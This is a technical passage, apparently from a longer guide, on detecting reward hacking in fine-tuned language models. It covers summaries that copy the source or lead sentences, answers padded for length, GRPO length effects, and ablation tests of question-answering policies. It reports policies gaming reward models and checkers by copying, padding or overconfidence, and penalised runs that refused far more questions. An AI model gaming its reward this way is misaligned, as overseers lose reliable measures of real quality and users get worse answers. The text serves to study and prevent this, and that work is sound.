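Counting sentences copied whole misses near-copies. If a policy deletes one word from the middle of a copied sentence, the sentence counts as new. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) defined two measures that handle near-copies better.

Both start by splitting the summary into *extractive fragments*. A program reads the summary from left to right. At each position it finds the longest run of words that also appears somewhere in the source, records that run as a fragment, and continues after it. If the next word doesn't appear in the source at all, the program skips it. Then:

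coverage = total words in fragments / words in the summary

density = sum of the squared fragment lengths / words in the summary

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that come from the source. Density is the average length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, counting words outside any fragment as zero.

Here is an invented example of a source text: "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge. Engineers found cracks in two supports last month."

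| Summary | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge. | 10 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 100/10 = 10.0 |
| The old bridge will close after engineers found cracks in two supports. | 3, 1, 6 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 46/12 = 3.8 |
| Engineers voted to close the council. | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 12/6 = 2.0 |

The third summary is false, though every word in it comes from the source. It has the same coverage as the first summary, which is a straight copy, but their densities differ. If a 20-word sentence is copied without its eleventh word, coverage is still 1 and density is 9.5, so the near-copy can still be detected.

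Density also helps distinguish lead-k from other copying. A summary that copies the article's first three sentences, each 20 words long, is one continuous fragment with a density of 60, while a summary that copies three 20-word sentences from different parts of the article has a density of about 20. Density cannot exceed the length of the summary, so comparisons are fair only between summaries of similar length.

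Neither measure has a natural threshold for collapse. Grusky and colleagues found that the human-written summaries in CNN/Daily Mail had higher coverage and density than those in any other dataset or publication they examined, so a policy trained to imitate them should copy a good deal. The useful comparisons are with the reference summaries and with the starting model's outputs on the same inputs.

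### Why labelers rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Their instructions told labelers to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but didn't tell them to mark down copying. The researchers judged the accuracy of 30 outputs per dataset themselves. The copying policies did far better than the versions that reworded, which often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. (The paper's text gives the copying policies' accuracy as 90% and 95%, but its counts of 26 and 29 out of 30 come to 87% and 97%. OpenAI's post repeats the counts.) The starting model already copied a few percent of its sentences, and it was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

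That doesn't explain why labelers had such a low opinion of the human summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers also suggest that labelers wanted to work quickly, so they checked for copying instead of judging quality, which takes much longer. The team couldn't control this well because each judgment had to be returned within about 30 minutes for online training.

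Agreement rates weakly support this account. When choosing among four TL;DR summaries, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a labeler and a researcher 38%. The difference between 46% and 38% is not much larger than its uncertainty.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by much of the same team, helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers trained their labelers carefully, but the labelers still rated lead-3 above the references on CNN/Daily Mail. When the researchers looked into this, they found that in 20 of 143 comparisons a labeler had scored lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference on a seven-point scale. In 13 of those 20 the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights that the news sites had written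 for readers who could already see the headline. So on news, labelers had good reasons to prefer a copy to the reference.

The evidence from TL;DR suggests that the 2019 labelers were hurried. They preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries 97% of the time, while Stiennon and colleagues report that simple extractive baselines did poorly on TL;DR with their own labelers. The later evaluation dropped very short and very long reference summaries, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

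### Why lead-k is strong on some datasets

Lead-3 does well on news partly because reporters put the main facts first. But Grusky and colleagues found that its score varies widely even within news. They divided their dataset of 1.3 million news articles, with summaries written by newsroom staff, according to how heavily each summary reused the article's wording. Lead-3's ROUGE-1 score was 53.1 where the summaries were mostly extracts, 25.2 where they were mixed and 13.7 where they were mostly reworded. It easily beat every other system on the first group, but lost narrowly to one trained system on the second and to two on the third.

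Lead-3 scored 38.6 on CNN/Daily Mail but only 13.0 on another collection of newswire articles, from the Document Understanding Conference. The human summaries in that collection are very short for the length of the articles, and three full sentences are too long to match them. Lead-1 might have been a fairer baseline there.

ROUGE measures wording shared with the reference summaries, so these differences partly reflect the references' style. Human raters also favored lead-3. They scored summaries of 60 Newsroom articles for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence, and lead-3 averaged 4.08, compared with 3.81 for the best summarization system.

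Outside news, the opening of a document often misses the main points. About one Reddit post in eight in Ziegler and colleagues' sample started with one of the six preamble words, and many others presumably start with background. Lead-k is even less suited to long court cases. *ARC* (2025), a study of how well language models cover the arguments in long documents, found that the content of reference summaries of Canadian legal cases comes from no consistent position in the source. A policy that scores well above lead-k on such documents might therefore still be copying from elsewhere in the text. Copying three random sentences is a useful second baseline, because it shows how much of the score comes from copying alone.

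### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labeling problem. They collected judgments in large batches instead of continuously, gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and checked their agreement throughout. When choosing between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team trained on TL;DR rather than CNN/Daily Mail because copying was already hard to beat on news. They used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and started reinforcement learning from a model already trained to imitate human summaries.

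They measured copying as the length of the longest sequence of word pairs shared with the source, again allowing gaps, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary. The results for the 6.7-billion-parameter models were as follows:

| System | Overlap on TL;DR | Overlap on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on TL;DR | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Supervised, then RL on TL;DR | 46.0% | 51.2% |
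| Human reference | – | 36.8% |

This time reinforcement learning slightly reduced copying in the larger model. In the smaller model, copying rose from 49.0% to 53.3% on TL;DR and from 59.5% to 64.8% on news, but neither level is close to the near-total copying of 2019.

The team changed several things at once, so the better labels may not be the only reason copying fell. In the 2019 experiments, starting from a supervised model was enough to cut whole-sentence copying on news from 98% to 30%.

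Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether copying could explain their labelers' choices by predicting that the labeler would prefer whichever summary in a pair copied more. The prediction was right 52.7% of the time for outputs of the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which is close to chance. For outputs of the smaller supervised model, it was right 58.0% of the time with labelers and 62.3% with the researchers. A mild preference for copying therefore doesn't have to come from carelessness, since the summaries that copied more may have been more accurate.

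They also tested the heuristics on the reward model, which any developer can do before starting reinforcement learning. The larger reward model preferred the human reference to lead-3 in only 56.4% of cases, and to three random sentences from the post in only 59.5%. Three random sentences scored higher than a human summary about 40% of the time, so the reward model would have offered only limited protection against a policy that copies. Summary length may have contributed, since this reward model also favored longer summaries.

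### Copying in current models

General-purpose models now copy only a little more than people do when they summarize. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) asked five open-weight models to summarize 35,621 scientific abstracts, most of them biomedical, in a sentence or so, and compared the results with researchers' own summaries. About 5% of the three-word runs in the human summaries came from the abstract, compared with 7% for Qwen3 and Llama 4 and up to 12% for DeepSeek-R1. Four of the five models wrote much longer summaries than the researchers did, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, these figures are a useful baseline for how much an ordinary model copies before fine-tuning.

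Training data also affects copying. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) trained small summarizers on the outputs of large models and found that using nine different large models made the small ones reword more.

Reinforcement learning can still lead a modern model to copy. The clearest recent case comes from a related task, writing long answers to questions from supplied passages. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, rewarding each answer for the share of its sentences that a checking model judged the passages to support. They measured the *copy share*, the share of an answer's words that fall inside exact matches of at least five words with the passages.

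Over training, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while exact match with the expected short answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The copy share rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If ρ is the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, then:

reward = support rate of the model's own sentences + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of its own)

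Suppose the checker accepts 90% of the sentences a model writes itself and 98% of those it copies. A model that copies one sentence in five scores 91.6%, and a model that copies everything scores 98%, without getting any better at writing supported sentences. In Pham and colleagues' data, the starting model's own sentences were unsupported 3.7 times as often as its copied ones.

Ziegler and colleagues' first explanation applies here, even though no human labelers were in the training loop. This doesn't settle what happened in 2019, but it shows that copying can take over without rushed labelers.

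The usual defenses caused other problems. With a KL penalty, the copy share stayed at 39.2%, but answers shortened to 60 words and refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. When Pham and colleagues subtracted a penalty for copying from the reward, the copy share fell to 11.8%, but the policy refused 64.5% of the questions. A low copy share is therefore reassuring only if answer length and the refusal rate have also held steady.

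Their own method did better. It gives credit only to sentences that the passages support, that the model didn't copy, and that add information beyond the question. In all 20 combinations of four models and five datasets, the trained policy copied less and refused less often than its starting model. The method's copying test only matches exact wording, though, so a very close paraphrase still counts as the model's own.

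*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for staying on topic and checked for a different kind of collapse, in which the summaries keep repeating topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 random outputs and found no such repetition, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%. But a policy that copied sentences about the right topic would have passed this check.

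### Position bias in current models

A model can favor the start of a document without copying its wording. Researchers measure this *position bias* by matching each piece of a summary to the most similar part of the source and recording where that part appears.

Summaries are often only slightly more similar to the beginning of the source than to the rest. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports average similarities of 0.83 to 0.86 between summaries and the beginning of the source, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and the end. The summary was at least 5% closer to the beginning than to the middle in only 4% to 8% of cases.

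Figures like these can't show bias by themselves, because the beginning may contain more of what matters. It is better to compare them with the parts of the document that human summaries draw on. *ARC* found that models favored the beginnings and ends of long documents. This did little harm on one dataset, where the human summaries had a similar pattern, but it led to poor coverage of the legal cases, where they didn't. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), models had to pick out passages as evidence for their summaries. All the untrained models neglected the middle, although the human summaries drew evenly on the whole document in every dataset but one. Training on documents with their sections shuffled could reduce the bias, but it somewhat lowered the quality of the evidence and citations.

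Changing the order of the inputs is another simple way to separate position from content, similar to moving a key fact within a document. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each set in all six possible orders. Summaries were closer in meaning, as measured by BERTScore, to whichever article came first. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and a measure of factual consistency showed no significant effect, so a check of shared wording alone would probably have missed it.

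Position bias isn't universal, either. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent advantage for comments at any position when GPT-5-mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model summarized lists of 500 and 1,000 public comments.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2026) tested models from billions to trillions of parameters on multiple-choice and multi-document tasks in five languages. Larger models showed less position bias, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost none. If this holds for summarization, a marked preference for opening sentences in a policy fine-tuned from a strong reasoning model is more likely to have come from the fine-tuning than from the starting model. Running the starting model on the same documents would test this.

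## Separating better answers from longer ones

Length is as easy to measure as copying but harder to interpret, because the extra words in a long answer may be padding, useful detail or both. To tell whether a policy has collapsed into writing longer answers, developers have to separate the part of its gain that comes with length from the rest.

### How length enters the reward

Length usually enters the reward through the people or models that compare outputs. If they pick the longer answer slightly more often, a reward model can use length to predict their choices. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng et al., 2023) describes length as a confounder. Length tends to accompany the content people want, so a reward model can fit their choices while learning little about content. The policy can then raise its reward on almost any input by writing more. Its samples always vary in length, so training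 can reinforce the longer ones from the first step.

A slight preference for longer answers in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured both preferences for three tasks in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT has questions that need long answers, and people chose between two answers to each. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes used to determine the preferred answer. RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote better and worse replies as instructed.

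| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among outputs for the same input | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The team then tracked individual comparisons through reward-model training. The reward models' confidence stayed low on most of them. When the models were confident and correct, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. Most of their confident mistakes were on comparisons where the preferred answer was shorter.

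The direction of the bias depends on what the judges look for. A reward model that the same team trained to recognize harmless answers had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are short and harmless. Training a policy on it did not lengthen the outputs.

### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal and colleagues' main experiment used Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. For each task, they started from a version with supervised fine-tuning and trained it against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF. They sorted the outputs of the starting model and the policy into buckets 20 tokens wide, and compared average rewards within each bucket. The *non-length reward gain* is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bucket:

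non-length reward gain = Σ (share of all outputs in bucket) × (policy's mean reward in bucket − starting model's mean reward in bucket)

In an invented example with two length buckets, short outputs earn 0.20 before training, long outputs earn 1.00, and 20% of outputs are long. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.36. After training, short outputs earn 0.25, long outputs earn 1.05, and 80% are long, so the average is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.89. The average rose by 0.53, but outputs within each bucket improved by only 0.05, so the non-length share of the gain is about 9%. The other 0.48 comes from moving 60% of the outputs into the long bucket, which already scored 0.80 higher.

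| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came with longer answers. The share that came without added length was higher on Stack, perhaps partly because the starting model's answers there were already close to the length limit.

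The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks because the starting model and the policy wrote answers of such different lengths that few length buckets contained both. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares of the gain not explained by length were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

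The measure also attributes to length any improvement that requires a longer answer. If a reward model correctly scores an answer higher for including a worked example, and the example adds 50 tokens, the gain counts as length. A low non-length share therefore means that the gain came with extra length, but it doesn't establish whether that length was useful.

### Training on length alone

The team also trained policies with no learned reward at all. The only reward was closeness to a target length L:

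reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 78-token answer on WebGPT, half the target, earns 0.5 whatever it contains. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared each system's outputs with the starting model's on 500 inputs per task. Each cell gives the win rate, then the average length in tokens.

| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
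|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| Length-only reward | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of 8 samples from the starting model | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

The starting model would win 50% of comparisons against itself, so gain is the win rate minus 50 points. The share of gain reproduced is the heuristic's gain divided by the policy's. It is 6/8 (75%) on WebGPT, 9/8 (113%) on Stack and 14/13 (108%) on RLCD. These shares are imprecise because each win rate has a 95% interval of about ±4 points. The win rates for the two rewards never differ by more than 2 points, but with 500 inputs the 90% interval for that difference is about ±5 points if the win rates are independent. The results are consistent with the two rewards performing equally, but they are too imprecise to establish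 this within a narrow margin.

Picking the longest of eight samples reproduced −25%, 88% and 15% of the gain from RLHF on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, respectively. On WebGPT and RLCD, the length-only policy beat this baseline while writing shorter answers. On Stack, the two were about equal in both length and win rate. So the judges weren't just rewarding length, and the length-only run must have changed something else about the answers.

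Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. A policy can reach a target length by repeating itself, but repetitive text is improbable under the starting model and so receives a large penalty. The policy gets a smaller penalty for writing the kind of fuller answer that the starting model sometimes produces. Consistent with this explanation, the runs without the penalty produced longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but neither win rate was clearly above 50%.

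A length-only reward is therefore different from a length heuristic. The experiment gives good reason to think that the learned rewards contributed little beyond length and the KL penalty, but it doesn't establish that the policies trained on them had collapsed into padding. On WebGPT, the learned-reward policy's answers were also about twice as long as the length-only policy's, so the two policies' outputs can't have matched closely.

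Changing the training to discourage length gives further evidence. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the new policy still won 49% of comparisons with the standard policy. The judges apparently got little from the extra 100 tokens. On Stack, the team discarded comparisons until the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer, by similar amounts. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model, and beat the standard policy 57% of the time, so better answers there did not require extra length.

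The same balancing failed on two other datasets. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, which is close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely fell, from 0.67 to 0.62, and the new policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

### Controlling for length in the comparison

Retraining is expensive, so developers more often try to remove the effect of length from the evaluation. The best-known method is regression. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. They fitted this formula to the judge's preferences:

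chance of preferring the model = logistic(m + φ × tanh(d/s) + i)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The term m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and i adjusts for how hard the instruction is. The term d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. Setting d to zero after fitting and averaging the predicted preferences gives the *length-controlled win rate*.

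Suppose m is 0.2, φ is 1, i is 0 and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The raw win rate is logistic(0.2 + 0.76), or about 72%. The length-controlled win rate is logistic(0.2), or about 55%, so about 17 of the model's 22 percentage points above 50% are associated with its longer answers.

The correction made AlpacaEval win rates much less sensitive to how detailed a model was told to be. When Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes between anonymous answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

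The method assumes that we want to compare answers of equal length. If a policy's answers are better because they are fuller, the length term absorbs some of that real improvement. The method also needs some pairs of answers with similar lengths. If every answer from the policy is twice as long as the baseline's, the prediction for equal lengths depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

Dubois and colleagues showed how badly a simple length correction can fail. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the failures to shortness. The published version limits the size of the length term, which reduced the figure to 12.2%.

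A more direct approach is to compare answers of similar length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a version of AlpacaEval that matches each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. They used it to evaluate Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO improved win rates, but by less with matched lengths than on the original test.

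Selecting starting-model samples that match the policy's answers in length can make the comparison unfair, because the only samples that long may be unusually rambling, as the poor results for longest-of-8 suggest. Prompting the starting model for a fuller answer is fairer and can give a strong baseline. Hu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for a detailed, relevant and logical response raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%. If a similar prompt makes the starting model perform as well as the policy, fine-tuning may have taught the policy little more than to write at length by default.

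Developers can also put a word limit in the instruction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the desired length is often undefined. For example, a request for information about a tennis player could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper added a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions, set to the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers, and used that shortest answer as the baseline. An answer over the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, a judge saw the instruction without the limit and chose the better answer.

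Automatically counting answers over the length limit as losses can hide why a model lost. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time, so its 29% win rate reflected these violations as well as the quality of its answers. A test for collapse should report the violation rate separately from the win rate among answers that obeyed the limit. If a policy beats the starting model without a limit but only ties with it when both obey one, its advantage probably came from length.

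### When the extra words carry information

One objection to all of these controls is that people may prefer longer answers because they contain more information. Hu and colleagues tested this by separating the amount of information in an answer from qualities such as correctness and consistency. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%. The win rate also fell when they asked for brief answers or for long ones full of broad, unrelated detail, but it rose when they asked for comprehensive ones. Their judge, also a GPT-4 model, was therefore responding to more than word count.

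Singhal and colleagues printed examples of both better answers and padding. Asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed each of the other options. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The policy made the same point and added several sentences of speculation, ending with the claim that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

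A padding test helps to tell whether a policy's answers are better or only longer. The test lengthens the starting model's answers to match the policy's without adding information. If the padded answers win nearly as often as the policy's, length alone can account for the gain. Pasting an answer three times is too obvious to be the only kind of padding, so it helps to try restated points, generic introductions and closing summaries too.

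In the compression test, an editor removes everything from the policy's answers that doesn't add a claim. Setting a target length is best avoided because it could force the editor to delete real content. If the answers shrink to about the length of the starting model's answers and then only tie with them, the extra words were padding. If they stay longer, someone should check whether the additional claims are true and relevant. Answers that add four facts and two errors contain more than padding, but they may still be worse than the starting model's.

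Editing also changes style, which judges may notice, so the same editor should rewrite both the starting model's and the fine-tuned model's answers under the same instructions. A human reader should check a sample of the edited pairs for claims lost in editing.

### Length bias in current reward models

Newer reward models don't all favor long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a kind of padding test on five reward models, four at or near the top of a current leaderboard and one older. For each grade-school math problem, they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or verbose.

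The older DeBERTa-based model could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it strongly favored correct answers that were verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A policy trained on such a model could collapse into giving short answers, so the shortest of n samples is worth running as a baseline alongside the longest.

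Measuring length bias across a whole set of prompts can miss bias among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published correction that reduces the correlation between reward and length across a set of prompts. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of that correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. Reinforcement learning usually compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation needs to be checked within each prompt.

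Removing the incentive for length can create a different problem. The same team trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and the runs without a penalty kept the starting model's accuracy and confidence. The researchers attribute the change to a reward model that favors confident answers, since a length penalty also discourages hedging.

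Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning and found none that reported enough to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user in the trained policy's outputs, together with correctness. A policy that gives shorter answers may still rely on a heuristic.

### Length effects in the training objective

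Outputs can also grow longer when the reward doesn't depend on length. In RLVR, a verifier usually checks only the final answer, yet policies often write more as training proceeds. Many researchers have taken this as a sign of better reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traced part of the growth to the GRPO formula, which divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens.

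Suppose two incorrect answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing the advantage by length gives each token in the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token in the long one −0.001. Training discourages the long mistake less strongly, so mistakes tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same effect and finds that training on incorrect answers contributes much of it.

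Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the original PPO formula doesn't include it. Singhal and colleagues used one of the five, so the loss may have caused some of the lengthening in their experiments. It probably wasn't the main cause, since their harmlessness run didn't produce longer outputs.

The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the number of tokens and no longer divides by the spread of rewards for each question. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on math problems, outputs grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward leveled off, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made incorrect answers much shorter. Reasoning performance was similar. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists noisier gradients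 as the disadvantage of Dr. GRPO.

The size and direction of the effect vary between setups. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 grade-school math problems. Incorrect answers grew slightly, from 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at about 212. There may have been only a handful of incorrect answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. In GSPO, a related method that adjusts whole outputs instead of single tokens, correct answers dominate the updates and outputs tend to shrink.

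*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect answers were longer than correct ones when GRPO trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base. That gap alone doesn't prove that GRPO's formula was responsible, because hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and tracking their lengths separately during training, is more informative. If only the incorrect answers get longer, the extra length isn't earning the reward.

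A second training run with a constant divisor tests the formula directly. If outputs stay short and accuracy is unchanged, the extra length was a by-product of the loss. If accuracy falls along with length, the policy may have been using the extra tokens to solve problems. Evaluating both policies and the starting model at each of several token limits would show how much accuracy the extra tokens add.

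## Testing whether a question-answering policy uses the question and the evidence

A policy can ignore its question or its evidence and still give normal-looking answers. Copying the question as an answer is obvious on a first reading, but it's harder to notice when a policy picks the likeliest-looking option without using the question, or searches for documents and then answers from memory. Developers can detect these heuristics by *ablation*, which means removing or replacing part of the input and measuring what changes.

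### Three kinds of ablation

- *Partial-input training* is how developers build a partial-input baseline. They train a fresh copy of the starting model on the policy's own training data, with the question or the evidence left out, so the policy itself plays no role in the test.
- *Deletion* means running the finished policy with the part removed. This measures what the policy does, but on a kind of input it may never have met in training, so a changed answer could just be confusion.
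- *Swapping* means replacing the question or passage with one from another test item. This also measures what the policy does, and the input still looks familiar.

Suppose a policy scores 70% on a four-choice test, where guessing earns 25%. The expected results are as follows:

| Ablation of the question | If the policy ignores the question | If the policy uses the question |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input training | A well-trained fresh model also scores about 70% | The fresh model could score anything from 25% up |
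| Deletion | Almost all answers stay the same, and the score stays near 70% | Many answers change, or the policy refuses, and the score falls |
| Swapping | Almost all answers stay the same | Most answers change, and they fit the new question where an option allows it |

If a policy can get 70% accuracy without using the question, then the choices alone are enough to get 70%. So if a policy gets 70% but a fresh model trained on only the choices gets 40%, either the policy uses the question or the fresh model was trained badly.

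A policy that samples its outputs will change some answers by chance. Running it twice on the ordinary input shows how often this happens. If 8% of answers differ between those two runs, a 10% change after a swap is little evidence that the policy uses the swapped input. The share of unchanged answers, like output match, is also more informative than accuracy.

### What the training data allow

Multiple-choice tests often contain enough cues for a model to do well without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the answer choices alone. They trained on a benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

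| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Some of the cues were simple. In one biology question the correct option was much longer than the rest, and in one chemistry question the correct option was the only one without a unit.

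The model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it, compared with 41% when they fine-tuned it. The fine-tuned model's score is the fairer comparison for a fine-tuned policy, because both had the same opportunity to learn the cues. The two methods can also rank datasets differently. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better (93% versus 87%).

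Part of each score comes from lucky guesses. If a model can identify the answer to a share s of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s) × chance. The 41% score on MMLU-Pro, which has ten choices per question, then gives an s of about 34%, while the 39% score on MMLU, which has four, gives about 19%. Real models don't divide questions so neatly, but the calculation shows why the MMLU result is weaker.

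A fresh partial-input model can also help find where a policy's gain came from. Developers can split the test questions by whether the partial-input model answers them correctly, then compare the policy with its starting model on each group. If fine-tuning added 20 points on the questions the partial-input model got right and 1 point on the rest, the policy probably learned the same cues as that model. If it added about 10 points on both groups, those cues can't explain much of the gain.

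### When the partial-input model fails

A low partial-input score doesn't prove that the data are free of shortcuts, because the model may have been too weak to find them. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa, an older model with roughly 500 million parameters. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag. On the ten-choice benchmarks, it couldn't fit even its training data and did no better than always picking the same option. Testing MMLU-Pro with DeBERTa alone would therefore have missed the benchmark's shortcuts.

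A shortcut can also require both parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence so that the pair of code words determined the label. For example, A with B meant "implies", A with F meant "contradicts" and A with D meant "neither". Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model given both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

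They found a milder version in the real data. A BERT model scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. With the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, so adding one word let the model answer 15% of the questions that the hypothesis-only model had missed (4.5 of 29.9 points). For instance, people looking at a camera in this dataset are often smiling, and the model correctly predicted "contradicts" when the last noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying".

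Deletion and swapping have the same limitation. A policy that picks whichever option shares the most words with the question will change its answers when the question changes, so it passes both tests even though it follows a trivial rule. These tests show only that the policy's answers depend on the question. Testing whether it understands the question requires cases where the cue points to a wrong answer, which can be created by, for example, renaming the items in a question.

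### When a model could cheat but doesn't

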